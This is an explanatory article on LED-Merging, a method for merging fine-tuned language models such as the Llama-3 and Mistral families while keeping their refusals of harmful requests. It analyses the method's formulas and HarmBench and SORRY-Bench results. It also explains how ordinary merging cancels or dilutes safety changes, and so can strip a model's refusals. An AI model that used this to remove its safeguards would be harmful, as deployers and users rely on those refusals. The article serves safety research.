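# LED-Merging: preserving safety alignment when merging language models

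## Why can merging language models weaken their refusals?

LED-Merging combines several fine-tuned versions of one language model into a single model that still refuses harmful requests. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) presented it at ACL, a leading computational linguistics conference, to fix a side effect of model merging. Merging is popular and takes little compute, but it can produce a model that is good at mathematics or code and answers requests that one of the original models would have refused. The name stands for the method's steps, which are location, election and disjoint merging.

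### Weights, fine-tuning and refusals

A language model consists of adjustable numbers, called weights, and fixed rules for using them to compute text. The models that Ma and colleagues merge have between 7 and 13 billion weights each. They call single weights "neurons", a word that usually means a unit combining many weights. Training sets the weights in stages. Pretraining on a huge body of text produces a base model, which continues a text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions. Fine-tuning trains the base model further on a narrower dataset and shifts most weights a little. Different developers fine-tune for different purposes, such as conversation, mathematics or code.

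Developers also use fine-tuning to produce refusals, training a model on examples or ratings that favour declining harmful requests. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) says this often produces a refusal mechanism, by which the model identifies a request as harmful and declines to carry it out. The paper distinguishes such training from defences outside the model, such as input and output filters. Because a refusal mechanism exists only as weight values, any operation that changes the weights can damage it, while external filters are unaffected. Someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it privately may have no such filter to fall back on.

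### Why people merge models

The obvious way to get one model that is good at mathematics, writes code and refuses harmful requests is to train it on all the relevant data together. Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, note that this training is expensive, needs every dataset at once, and takes a good deal of work to find a data mixture that helps all the tasks. Often the data are also unavailable. Davari and Belilovsky (2023), in *Model Breadcrumbs*, give the example of healthcare, where privacy rules can keep training data closed even though the model fine-tuned on them is public.

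Merging needs only the models' weights. The merged model is no larger or slower to run than one of the original models, whereas an ensemble runs several models and combines their outputs. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) describes how merging went from a niche technique to a mainstream part of model development in about two years, with ready-made toolkits such as MergeKit and merged models at the top of public leaderboards.

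That arithmetic on weights works at all depends on a shared base model. Two networks trained from scratch can compute the same function with their internal units in a different order, and averaging them then mixes parts that have nothing to do with each other. Models fine-tuned from one base keep the order they inherited. They also stay close together, and Song and Zheng give a standard bound that shows why closeness helps. Write $\mathcal{L}$ for the loss, a number that is low when a model does well, and $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ for the weights of the two parents. Their average $\theta_{\text{avg}}$ then satisfies

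$$\mathcal{L}(\theta_{\text{avg}}) \le \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathcal{L}(\theta_1)+\mathcal{L}(\theta_2)\big) + \tfrac{L}{8}\,\lVert\theta_1-\theta_2\rVert^2,$$

where $L$ limits how sharply the loss can curve. Closeness shrinks the last term. It does nothing for the first. Let the loss measure how badly a model handles harmful requests, and suppose the safety model does well on it while the code model does badly. The mean of the two is already mediocre, and the bound allows the merged model to be just as mediocre. An ability that only one parent has gets no protection from it.

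### Task vectors, and how they cancel

Most current methods describe merging in terms that Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, introduced. The task vector of a fine-tuned model is its weights minus the base model's weights, $\tau_i = \theta_i - \theta_{\text{base}}$, one entry for each weight. To merge, one adds the task vectors back to the base model:

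$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \sum_i \lambda_i \tau_i.$$

The scaling factor $\lambda_i$ sets how much each parent contributes. With one task vector and a factor of 1, the formula returns the fine-tuned model.

Task vectors can carry unwanted behaviour as readily as skills. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early language model, on toxic internet comments, after which 57% of its outputs were toxic. Subtracting the resulting task vector from the original model cut its rate of toxic output from 4.8% to 0.8% and barely harmed its general language modelling. Adding a random vector of the same size had no effect, so the reduction depended on the task vector's direction. Merging can cause a similar subtraction by accident, when one parent's task vector partly cancels another's.

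Two invented weights are enough to show it. Suppose refusals depend mainly on the first and coding skill mainly on the second.

| | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50 | −0.20 |
| Safety model | 0.80 | −0.10 |
| Code model | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Safety task vector | +0.30 | +0.10 |
| Code task vector | −0.30 | +0.40 |
| Merged model, both scaling factors 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

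The first weight ends up at the value it had before any refusal training. The second has moved in the same direction as in the code model, but further. Halving the code model's scaling factor raises the first weight to 0.65, which restores half of the safety change, but it also halves the code model's contribution to the second weight, because each parent has a single factor that applies to both weights.

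Ilharco and colleagues compared task vectors from eight image-classification tasks and found most pairs close to orthogonal (at right angles). They suspect this is why adding the vectors works as well as it does. Merges of two models kept 98.9% of the specialists' accuracy on average, and a merge of all eight kept 91.2%. But orthogonality only means that agreements and conflicts balance out across all the weights, so two models can still change many individual weights in opposite directions. Yadav and colleagues counted these sign conflicts among the largest changes and found that they occur even between two models and increase with every model added.

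### Four merging methods

Ma and colleagues later compare LED-Merging with four older methods. One of them, Task Arithmetic, uses the formula above unchanged, with the scaling factor chosen by trying values on held-out data. It has no step for handling conflicts.

TIES-Merging first trims each task vector, keeping the largest changes (the top 20% in the default recipe) and resetting the rest to zero. Yadav and colleagues justify this with a test on eleven tasks, in which keeping only the top 20% barely reduced performance. The method then elects a sign for each weight by adding up the surviving changes and taking the sign of the total. Finally, it averages only the nonzero changes that agree with the elected sign and adds the scaled result to the base model.

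When two models are merged and their changes to a weight have opposite signs, TIES-Merging keeps only the larger change. If the code model had moved the first weight in the table by −0.40 instead of −0.30, Task Arithmetic would set the merged weight to 0.40. TIES-Merging would discard the safety model's +0.30, and with it the refusal training at that weight. With a scaling factor of 1, the merged weight would be 0.10, even further from the safety model's 0.80. The same rule protects refusals at weights where the safety model made the larger change.

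Within each layer, Model Breadcrumbs sorts the weight changes from fine-tuning by size and drops the smallest as noise and the very largest as outliers. It then adds the rest to the base model with a common scaling factor. Davari and Belilovsky contrast this with TIES-Merging, which ranks changes across the whole model and removes only the small ones, a procedure that tends to strip changes from the early layers. They also found that settings tuned on a few tasks can be reused when more tasks are added to the merge. Model Breadcrumbs could weaken refusals if part of the effect of safety training lies in a few unusually large changes, because it would delete them.

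*Model Stock* (Jang, Yun and Han, 2024) takes a different approach, estimating the centre of many fine-tuned models from only two. Jang, Yun and Han fine-tuned CLIP, a model that links images and text, fifty times on one image-recognition task, varying only the random seed. Within each layer, the task vectors had nearly the same length, and the angle between any two was nearly the same. The fine-tuned models therefore lie on a thin shell around a common centre, and averages closer to that centre scored better. Getting close to it by averaging alone takes dozens of models.

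The geometry is short enough to follow. Measure everything from the base model, call the common length $l$ and the angle $\theta$. The centre is the average of very many task vectors, so its inner product with any one of them is $l^2\cos\theta$. The midpoint between two task vectors has squared length $l^2(1+\cos\theta)/2$. Dividing the first by the second shows how far to travel from the base model towards the midpoint in order to come as near as possible to the centre:

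$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = t\,\theta_{\text{avg}} + (1-t)\,\theta_{\text{base}}, \qquad t = \frac{2\cos\theta}{1+\cos\theta}.$$

Model Stock pulls the merged model towards the base model, and the pull gets stronger as the angle between the task vectors widens. Ma and colleagues leave this out of their one-line description, which mentions only the averaging of two fine-tuned models. At an angle of 60 degrees, $t$ is two thirds. At a cosine of 0.1, which is roughly what "close to orthogonal" means, $t$ drops to 0.18. Since the average already halves each task vector, the safety model's task vector enters at about 9% of its strength. Jang and colleagues derived the rule for repeated runs of a single task, not for merging a safety model with a code model. If the task vectors of those two models are as far apart as those of the image classifiers, the merged model will be mostly the base model.

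Because a base model has little refusal training, this pull toward it can also weaken safeguards, separately from cancellation. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) blended two instruction-tuned models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B, back into their own base models in varying proportions. Scores on ToxiGen, a test of toxic output, fell as the base model's share grew and settled near the base model's own level of roughly 43 to 60%. Scores for hazardous knowledge hardly changed. The researchers argue that such a merge adds no new risk, because the base model is already public and sets a floor for safety. That is a fair point about overall public risk, but it is less reassuring to someone who deploys the merged model and relies on it to refuse. The argument also doesn't extend to merges with a specialist model, because the specialist may comply with harmful requests more readily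 than the base model does.

All four methods use the size, sign or angle of the changes. None of these indicates whether a given change contributes to refusals or to coding skill.

### From a known problem to a remedy without training

Hammoud and colleagues (2024) made the problem widely known in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch*. They applied several popular merging methods to groups of expert models and tested whether the merged models kept the experts' skills and still behaved safely. The merged models inherited the experts' misalignment along with their skills. To address this, the researchers generated synthetic safety examples and synthetic examples from each expert's field, then used both in existing merging methods that use data to tune how much each parent model contributes. The tuning then optimised for safe behaviour as well as expertise.

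Others trained the merged model further on safety data. Ma and colleagues object that this requires labelled examples and computing time, which rules it out where privacy is strict or resources are limited. They also object that it doesn't address the cause, which in their view is that merging methods select weights by size and let changes for different tasks interfere with each other. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) independently supports the objection about data, noting that the high-quality safety data behind a model's original alignment are generally inaccessible and that substitutes tend to be worse.

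However, an earlier merging method had already made specialist models safer. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2025) proposed it, although Ma and colleagues cite that paper as one of two examples of additional alignment training.

### The tests

The evaluation compares LED-Merging with competing methods on six benchmarks. HarmBench, a safety benchmark, contains 510 harmful behaviours, 400 of them text-only, in areas such as cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, harassment and misinformation. Mazeika and colleagues score it by attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that a model fulfils according to a judge model, so lower is safer. SORRY-Bench measures how often a model complies with unsafe instructions, which Ma and colleagues also report as an ASR.

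GSM8K contains grade-school math word problems, and MATH contains much harder competition problems. The score on each is the share of correct answers. In MBPP, the model writes short Python programs. HumanEvalPack adds code repair and explanation to an older set of programming problems. The score on both code tests is Pass@1, the share of tasks on which the model's first attempt passes the test cases.

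## How does LED-Merging choose which weight changes to keep?

Ma and colleagues attribute the loss of refusals to two faults in earlier merging methods. The first, "neuron misidentification", is selecting weight changes by size, which misses weights that matter for safety because the size of a change doesn't reliably predict its effect. LED-Merging instead ranks weights by an estimate of how much they matter for a task. The second fault, "neuron interference", occurs when the changes for different tasks fall on the same weights and damage each other. LED-Merging prevents this by never letting two tasks change the same weight.

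The criticism of selecting weight changes by size applies to TIES-Merging and Model Breadcrumbs, but Ma and colleagues also direct it at Task Arithmetic and Model Stock, which don't select individual weights. If those two methods weaken refusals, they must do so by cancelling or diluting the safety model's changes.

### Do safety and other skills use the same weights?

In support of the second diagnosis, Ma and colleagues measured how far the important weights overlap in the Llama-3-8B family. They ranked the weights by importance for safety and, separately, for mathematics and for code. Then they took the top 20% of each ranking and compared the sets layer by layer with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of weights in both sets by the number in at least one:

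$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

The values range from 0 for sets with nothing in common to 1 for identical sets. They were high in most layers, and higher in the attention layers, which carry information between positions in a text, than in the MLP layers, which process each position separately. The researchers infer that attention layers hold more general knowledge and that MLP layers are more specialised.

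The discussion gives no baseline for a "high" index. Two random sets, each containing 20% of the weights, share 4% of all weights on average and together cover 36%, so chance alone would produce an index of about 0.11. If the two sets had half their members in common, the index would be 0.33, and they would share 2.5 times as many weights as expected by chance.

Even an overlap well above chance is only indirect evidence of conflict. Some weights probably matter for producing any coherent text, and these will rank high for safety, mathematics and code alike. A weight's importance also doesn't show how fine-tuning changed it, and two models conflict at a weight only if fine-tuning moved it in opposite directions. The sign conflicts that the TIES-Merging researchers counted are more direct evidence.

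The overlap seems to conflict with *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024), which described safety weights as largely separate from utility weights, the ones behind a model's general usefulness. Ma and colleagues took their overlap measurement from that same paper. How separate the two groups appear depends largely on how one selects safety weights. In one procedure, Wei and colleagues listed the weights that scored highest on safety data, then removed every weight that also scored high on utility data, trying cut-offs between 0.1% and 90%. The remaining weights are separate from the top utility weights by construction. The two descriptions are therefore compatible, since many important weights can serve both safety and usefulness while a smaller group matters mainly for safety. LED-Merging relies on the smaller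 group because it gives up the shared weights.

### Location

The location step gives every weight an importance score. It uses SNIP, a score from research on pruning, the practice of deleting weights that a network can do without. For each task $i$ the method needs a location dataset $\mathcal{X}_i$ of questions $x$ with answers $y$. The loss on one pair is $\mathcal{L}(x) = -\log p(y\mid x)$, which is low when the model considers the answer likely. The score is then

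$$I(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{X}_i}\,\big|\,\theta \odot \nabla_{\theta}\mathcal{L}(x)\,\big|.$$

Here $\nabla_{\theta}\mathcal{L}(x)$ is the gradient, which measures how fast the loss rises as each weight increases. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry, and $\mathbb{E}$ means averaging over the dataset.

The product of a weight and its gradient estimates how deleting the weight would change the loss. Setting a weight $w$ with gradient $g$ to zero moves it by $-w$, so the loss changes by roughly $-wg$. A weight of 0.80 with a gradient of 0.05 scores 0.04, and a weight of 0.10 with a gradient of 0.60 scores 0.06, so the smaller weight ranks higher. The estimate is rough because it assumes that the gradient stays constant as the weight goes to zero and that the other weights don't change, but it can score billions of weights in one pass over the data.

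Ma and colleagues include the absolute value in their step-by-step listing of the algorithm but omit it from the equation that defines the score. The listing must be correct. Without the absolute value, weights with a large positive product would rank highest. Deleting those weights would lower the loss, so the method would select the weights that hinder the task and rank the most useful ones last. Positive and negative products from different examples would also cancel in the average.

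More importantly for merging, the score uses the whole weight rather than the change fine-tuning made to it, although LED-Merging has to choose which changes to keep. A weight that fine-tuning barely moved can therefore score high, even though keeping its change has almost no effect. Multiplying the gradient by the task vector $\tau_i$ instead would estimate the effect of undoing the change, which is more relevant to that choice. Ma and colleagues chose SNIP for its balance of computation and performance. They compared it with random selection and with Wanda, a pruning score that needs no gradients, but not with a score based on the change.

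### Election

For each task, the method computes the scores twice on the same data, once in the fine-tuned model and once in the base model. In each it marks the top fraction $r_i$ of weights, the mask ratio. Call the fine-tuned model's set $F_i$ and the base model's set $B_i$. The election step keeps the weights that are in both:

$$S_i = F_i \cap B_i.$$

The base model's set differs between tasks because its scores depend on each task's data, though the paper's own notation doesn't show this. With a mask ratio of 0.4, the election keeps 40% of the weights if the two rankings are identical and about 16% if they are unrelated. Fine-tuning changes most weights only slightly, so the real figure is probably nearer 40%.

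According to Ma and colleagues, a weight that scores high in one model need not score high in the other, so using both scores locates the relevant weights more accurately than relying on size. This explains why the two rankings carry different information, but not why a weight should have to score high in both. For safety, one might expect the opposite rule to work better, because weights that became important for refusing only through safety training would score high in the safety model and low in the base model, and the election discards their changes. It keeps changes to weights that already mattered, before any safety training, for predicting the answers in the safety data. The main evidence for the rule is that it scored better than using either ranking alone.

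### Disjoint merging

The last step compares the elected sets across tasks and drops every weight that appears in more than one. A mask $m_i$ records the outcome, with a 1 for each weight elected for task $i$ alone and a 0 everywhere else. The merge is then Task Arithmetic with masks:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \sum_i \lambda_i\, \tau_i \odot m_i.$$

Each weight in the merged model therefore equals either its base value or its base value plus the scaled change from exactly one parent.

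Suppose a model has ten weights and the mask ratio is 0.4, so each ranking selects its top four weights. On the safety data, these are weights 1, 2, 3 and 7 in the safety model and 1, 2, 3 and 9 in the base model. The election step keeps the weights in both lists, {1, 2, 3}. On the mathematics data, the top four are 3, 4, 6 and 8 in the mathematics model and 3, 4, 6 and 10 in the base model, so the election step keeps {3, 4, 6}. Weight 3 is in both elected sets, so the disjoint step removes it from each. With scaling factors of 1, the merge gives the following result.

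| Weight | Base value | Safety change | Mathematics change | Elected for | Merged value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | +0.30 | −0.30 | Safety | 0.80 |
| 2 | −0.20 | +0.10 | +0.05 | Safety | −0.10 |
| 3 | 0.40 | +0.25 | −0.10 | Both | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.10 | −0.05 | +0.20 | Mathematics | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.30 | +0.15 | +0.10 | Neither | 0.30 |
| 6 | −0.60 | +0.20 | −0.10 | Mathematics | −0.70 |
| 7 to 10 | any | any | any | Neither | Base value |

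LED-Merging works best on weight 1, where it keeps the safety model's full value. Task Arithmetic would leave that weight at 0.50, as in the earlier two-weight example.

At weight 3, LED-Merging discards both tasks' changes. Its formulas treat safety like any other task, so a weight that matters for both refusals and mathematics goes back to the value it had before any refusal training. The older methods would be better for safety here. Task Arithmetic would set the weight to 0.55, and TIES-Merging, which keeps the larger of two opposed changes, would set it to 0.65.

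The disjoint step also ignores the direction of the changes. If both parents had moved weight 3 upwards, their changes would not have conflicted, but the method would still have discarded both. Because it prevents interference by removing all overlap, it loses more changes when the tasks share more weights.

This means that raising the mask ratio for mathematics can remove changes from safety, and vice versa. Suppose a higher ratio for mathematics added weight 2 to the mathematics set. Weight 2 would then be contested and would revert from −0.10 to −0.20, so safety would lose a change and mathematics would gain nothing at that weight.

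### An error in the printed formula

Equation 3 of the paper, which defines the disjoint step, doesn't do this for a merge of two models. With $S_i$ again for the weights elected for task $i$, and $D_i$ for those that remain after the step, it amounts to

$$D_i = S_i - \bigcup_{|J|\ge 2,\ J\subsetneq [K]}\ \bigcap_{j\in J} S_j.$$

$K$ is the number of tasks, $[K]$ is the set of all tasks, and $J$ is any group of at least two tasks. The intersection contains the weights elected for every task in $J$. The union combines these weights across groups, and the minus sign removes them from task $i$'s set. The symbol $\subsetneq$ is a problem because it limits $J$ to groups smaller than the full set of tasks.

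Excluding the full set does no harm with three tasks, because the formula covers all three pairs and any weight elected for all three tasks already belongs to each pair. With two tasks, the only pair is the full set, which the symbol excludes, so the formula removes nothing. Weight 3 in the example would then receive both changes and end up at 0.55. Five of the seven LED-Merging results in the paper come from two-way merges.

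The code behind those results almost certainly differs from the printed formula. When Ma and colleagues tested a two-way merge of Mistral models with and without the disjoint step, the attack success rate was far higher without it. Under the printed formula, both versions would have been the same model. Their project page also describes the intended result as a set of weights "uniquely attributed" to one task, which the formula yields if $\subsetneq$ is replaced with the ordinary subset sign $\subseteq$.

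The algorithm listing contains a separate error. It computes the disjoint set but then builds the mask from the elected set, so the disjoint step has no effect, however many models are merged. The paper's equation for the mask is correct. Anyone who reimplements LED-Merging from the text has to correct both errors.

### What the method needs

All the parents must descend from the same base model, and that model must be available, because the method subtracts its weights and also scores them. Ma and colleagues leave merging models from different families to future work.

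The method also needs question-and-answer pairs for every task in the merge. For safety, harmful requests paired with refusals would be the natural choice. In describing their experiments, Ma and colleagues don't name the location datasets or give their size, so it is hard to judge how much data the method needs or how much the choice of data affects the results. Ranking weights probably takes far fewer examples than fine-tuning, but they don't test this.

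Computing the gradients requires running both models forwards and backwards over the data. A three-way merge takes six sets of scores, two for each task. For a model with 8 billion weights stored at two bytes each, the weights fill 16 gigabytes and the gradients another 16, not counting intermediate results. Computing the gradients is much less demanding than fine-tuning, which repeats the computation many times and usually stores further numbers for every weight. But it is more demanding than the older methods, which combine weight files without running a model. Ma and colleagues describe the overhead as minimal but report no running times.

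Each task has its own mask ratio and scaling factor, which Ma and colleagues chose by grid search, trying combinations and keeping the best. They recommend a mask ratio of 0.1 to 0.4 for safety and 0.4 to 0.9 for mathematics and for code, and a scaling factor of 0.5 to 1.0. They don't state the step size, but with steps of 0.1 and one scaling factor for all parents, a full grid for a three-way merge has 864 combinations. Testing each one requires building the merged model, generating its answers to test questions and scoring them. Model Stock, one of the four older methods, needs no search because it has no settings to tune.

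For Llama-3, the README of the released code lists mask ratios of 0.1 for safety, 0.4 for mathematics and 0.5 for code, with a scaling factor of 0.9 for all three parent models. The safety model can therefore change at most a tenth of the weights, and it doesn't contribute to those that a specialist also elects. Suppose each elected set is as large as its ratio allows and the sets overlap only by chance. The mathematics set would then include 40% of the safety weights, and the code set would include half of the rest. The safety model would contribute to 3% of all weights in the three-way merge and to 6% in a merge with the mathematics model alone. If the elected sets overlap more than chance predicts, as measurements on this model family suggest, these shares would be smaller.

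Ma and colleagues call LED-Merging "training-free", which is accurate in that no step adjusts weights to reduce a loss. The method uses gradients only to rank the weights, and it produces the merged values by adding and masking numbers from earlier training. It still requires tuning, and it needs labelled examples for the specialist tasks as well as for safety. Ma and colleagues criticise repairing a merged model with safety training for also needing labelled examples. For a public medical model trained on closed patient records, an outsider would lack the obvious data for locating its important weights. Public medical questions might work instead, but Ma and colleagues did not test such substitutes.

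## How does it compare with other merging methods?

Ma and colleagues merged models from three families. In the Llama-3-8B family, the safety model is Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the mathematics model is MAmmoTH2-8B-Plus and the code model is Replete-Coder-Llama3-8B. In the Llama-2-13B family, the corresponding models are WizardLM-13B, WizardMath-13B and llama-2-13b-code-alpaca. The Mistral-7B family has no code model, so its only merge combines Mistral-7B-Instruct for safety with MetaMath-Mistral-7B for mathematics. All three safety models are general instruction-following models rather than models specialized for safety.

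According to the instructions Ma and colleagues released with their code, HarmBench's own classifier, a fine-tuned Llama-2-13B, judges the answers to the 400 text-only requests, and a fine-tuned Mistral-7B judges the SORRY-Bench answers. For HumanEvalPack, the instructions include only the Python repair task, so the score reflects fixing faulty functions, not explaining code.

Ma and colleagues also tuned the older methods by grid search, except Model Stock, but the searches differed a lot in size. If all scaling factors moved in steps of 0.1, a two-way LED-Merging search would cover 144 combinations, against 18 for TIES-Merging, 12 for Model Breadcrumbs and 6 for Task Arithmetic. Trying more combinations gives a method more chances to find one that happens to suit the test. The TIES-Merging search also tried keeping only the largest 50%, 70% or 90% of changes, not the method's default of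 20%.

### Safety

The table gives scores for the parent models and the three-way merges in the two families that have such merges. Lower is better on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, and higher is better on the other tests. A dash means there is no score, either because Ma and colleagues didn't test that parent on that skill or because the merged model's answers were unusable.

| Family | Model | HarmBench | SORRY-Bench | GSM8K | MBPP | HumanEvalPack |
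|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Safety model | 21.50 | 18.67 | 81.05 | 1.00 | 3.65 |
| | Mathematics model | 42.00 | 50.60 | 79.00 | – | – |
| | Code model | 61.25 | 90.40 | – | 33.60 | 42.68 |
| | Model Stock | 23.25 | 17.78 | 52.92 | 47.80 | 36.59 |
| | Model Breadcrumbs | 38.25 | 40.44 | – | 49.40 | 36.59 |
| | Task Arithmetic | 32.00 | 38.44 | 13.12 | 21.80 | 9.15 |
| | TIES-Merging | 41.25 | 46.44 | 53.01 | 50.20 | 30.34 |
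| | LED-Merging | 20.75 | 10.44 | 52.39 | 44.60 | 36.59 |
| Llama-2-13B | Safety model | 28.25 | 32.44 | 52.16 | 31.40 | 26.22 |
| | Mathematics model | 45.75 | 56.67 | 64.22 | – | – |
| | Code model | 15.50 | 12.44 | – | 22.82 | 22.56 |
| | Model Stock | – | – | 25.17 | 6.20 | 15.85 |
| | Model Breadcrumbs | 44.75 | 40.44 | 65.81 | 28.40 | 20.73 |
| | Task Arithmetic | 35.00 | 37.78 | 61.56 | 25.80 | 16.46 |
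| | TIES-Merging | 38.25 | 40.22 | 62.92 | 31.40 | 26.83 |
| | LED-Merging | 4.00 | 17.11 | 46.40 | 23.80 | 17.68 |

LED-Merging has the lowest attack success rate of the five methods on both safety tests in both three-way merges. On Llama-2-13B, its HarmBench rate is 4.00%, against 35.00% for Task Arithmetic. In the Mistral merge, its rate is 16.00%, against 55.75% for Task Arithmetic and 62% for TIES-Merging. Differences of 30 or 40 points are too large to plausibly be due to sampling error.

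The result that Ma and colleagues emphasise most is closer. When they merged the Llama-3 safety and code models, LED-Merging produced a model with a HarmBench rate of 14.75%, against 21.50% for the safety model alone and 17.25% for Model Stock. The other three methods were far behind, at 38.00% to 45.00%. On 400 requests, 14.75% is 59 fulfilled requests and 17.25% is 69. If the two samples were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

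$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1475\times 0.8525}{400}+\frac{0.1725\times 0.8275}{400}}\approx 0.026,$$

or 2.6 percentage points. The difference is 2.5 points, and it would have to be about 5 to pass the usual 95% threshold. Because both models answered the same requests, a paired test would be more sensitive, but even that would find a significant difference only if the judge's verdicts on the two models differed for no more than about 26 requests. So the HarmBench scores don't establish that LED-Merging is safer than Model Stock here.

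The improvement over the safety model itself is better supported. It amounts to 27 fewer fulfilled requests, about two and a half standard errors, but it appears in only one of the three Llama-3 merges. The safety-plus-mathematics merge has a rate of 21.00% and the three-way merge 20.75%, both practically level with the safety model's 21.50%. These two merges preserve the safety model's refusals, which is the method's purpose and which most of the other merges failed to do, but they don't improve on them. LED-Merging does better on SORRY-Bench, where all three Llama-3 merges scored between 10% and 12%, well below the safety model's 18.67%.

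The Llama-2-13B results are harder to interpret because the code model is the safest parent on HarmBench. It fulfils 15.50% of the requests, while the model meant to supply safety fulfils 28.25%. LED-Merging's merge of these two models fulfils 14.75%, about the same as the code model alone. Its merge of the safety and mathematics models fulfils 13.75%, although both parents fulfil at least 28%, so preserving a parent's refusals can't explain that result. The three-way merge is the safest of LED-Merging's three 13B merges on HarmBench but the least safe on SORRY-Bench.

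### Mathematics and code

Merging hurt mathematics most. The Llama-3 three-way merge scored 52.39% on GSM8K, while the safety model scored 81.05% and the mathematics model 79.00%. Because the safety model was slightly better than the specialist on GSM8K, merging could only have helped on harder problems. On MATH, which has harder problems, the specialist scored 36.72% and the safety model 24.56%, but LED-Merging's two-way merge of them scored only 16.12%. Compared with the safety model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this merge did worse on both mathematics tests, though it fulfilled fewer requests on SORRY-Bench, and it showed no clear change on HarmBench.

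The Mistral merge scored 50.34% on GSM8K, about the same as its safety parent's 50.19%. On Llama-2-13B, the safety parent scored 52.16%, the two-way merge with the mathematics model 43.97% and the three-way merge 46.40%. Adding a mathematics specialist through LED-Merging therefore did not raise the GSM8K score noticeably above the safety model's in any of the three families.

Other methods also did badly on Llama-3, where the best two-way result was Model Stock's 59.67%. On Llama-2-13B, though, Task Arithmetic, TIES-Merging and Model Breadcrumbs all scored between 61% and 66%, close to the specialist's 64.22%. Those merges gained mathematical ability but refused fewer harmful requests, fulfilling between 31% and 48% of those in HarmBench. LED-Merging kept more of the refusals but did worse at mathematics. MATH scores don't help in choosing between the methods, since every 13B merge scored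 below the safety parent's 7.42%. LED-Merging's three-way merge came closest, at 5.84%.

Code skills survived better on Llama-3. LED-Merging's safety-plus-code merge scored 47.2% on MBPP, above the code model's 33.60%, and 37.80% on HumanEvalPack, somewhat below the code model's 42.68%. Model Stock, which has no settings and needs no data, scored 47.00% and 39.02%, and roughly matched LED-Merging on this merge when safety scores are also considered. On the three-way merge, Model Stock equalled or slightly beat LED-Merging on all four skill tests, and LED-Merging's clear advantage was on SORRY-Bench.

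The Llama-3 safety model's own code scores look wrong. Ma and colleagues give it 1.00% on MBPP, but Meta's model card lists 62.2% for the same model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on HumanEval, another test of writing short Python programs. A likely explanation is that the model surrounded its code with conversational text or formatting that the scoring software couldn't run. If so, merging may have raised the MBPP score partly by changing the form of the answers, which would also explain why all five methods beat the code specialist in the two-way merge. That casts some doubt on MBPP as a measure of how much coding skill these merges retained.

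On Llama-2-13B, LED-Merging's merge of the safety and code models had the best score of any method on one code test, MBPP (33.80%), but scored only 15.85% on the other, HumanEvalPack. The two models it combined scored 26.22% and 22.56% on HumanEvalPack, and the Task Arithmetic, TIES-Merging and Model Breadcrumbs merges all scored between 28% and 33%.

### Where the paper's claims and its tables disagree

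In the abstract, Ma and colleagues report a 31.4% decrease in harmful responses on HarmBench. This is a relative reduction, from 21.50% to 14.75%, and applies only to the safety-plus-code merge. For the other two Llama-3 merges, the relative reduction is between 2% and 4%. Ma and colleagues also cite a 75.9% reduction for the safety-plus-code merge, which is correct but measured from the code model's rate of 61.25%.

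The abstract's other main figure, "preserving 95% of utility performance", is harder to defend. Ma and colleagues' example is a GSM8K score of 52.39% with Llama-3, but that is 66.3% of the mathematics specialist's score, as they write in the body of the paper, and 64.6% of the safety model's. The 95% may come from their tuning experiments on Mistral, where a figure caption marks settings with less than 5% utility loss.

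The body of the paper also credits the merge of the safety and mathematics models with the 52.39% score and a HarmBench rate of 20.75%, but both numbers belong to the three-way merge. The two-way merge scored 49.89% and 21.00%. The project page has the same mistake in its text, directly below a table with the correct figures.

Ma and colleagues combine results from two different Llama-2-13B merges when they attribute an MBPP score of 33.8% and a HarmBench rate of 4% to "multi-task merging". The safety-plus-code merge scored 33.8% on MBPP but had a HarmBench rate of 14.75%, while the three-way merge had a HarmBench rate of 4% but scored 23.80% on MBPP. They also write that Model Stock's merge of the 13B safety and code models fell to 6.20% on MBPP, but their table gives 14.00% for that merge and 6.20% for Model Stock's three-way merge.

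All these slips favour LED-Merging, though the gap between 49.89% and 52.39% is small. The claim that safety gains stay consistent across model sizes is a bigger overstatement. Relative to each family's safety model, the HarmBench reduction ranges from 2% to 31% on Llama-3-8B and from 48% to 86% on Llama-2-13B. The experiment also varies model family and parent models along with size, so it couldn't isolate the effect of size even if the reductions were similar.

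### Methods missing from the comparison

None of the four competing methods was designed to protect refusals. The comparison would be more demanding if it included methods that were, some of which already existed. One is MergeAlign, from *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, which adds the task vectors of a specialist and a safety-aligned model to their common base. It is close to Task Arithmetic, but its developers chose the parent models specifically to make a specialist safer. Ma and colleagues cite MergeAlign but don't test it.

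*Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* describes an even simpler approach. It starts with a model that already refuses harmful requests, fine-tunes it for a new task, and then merges the weights from before and after fine-tuning. The earlier weights restore some of the refusals that fine-tuning removed. This approach suits a developer who does the fine-tuning, but not someone who downloads a specialist model that another developer trained directly from the base model.

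DARE, a general-purpose method that Ma and colleagues also cite, would have been an informative control. As Yang, Qian and colleagues (2026) explain in *ReasonAny*, it deletes entries of each task vector at random and scales up the rest. If it deletes 90% of the entries, it multiplies the remaining tenth by ten, which keeps the expected total change the same. Random deletion leaves few weights that two parents both change, so DARE reduces interference without measuring the weights' importance. Comparing it with LED-Merging would help separate the benefit of picking the right weights from the benefit of changing fewer of them.

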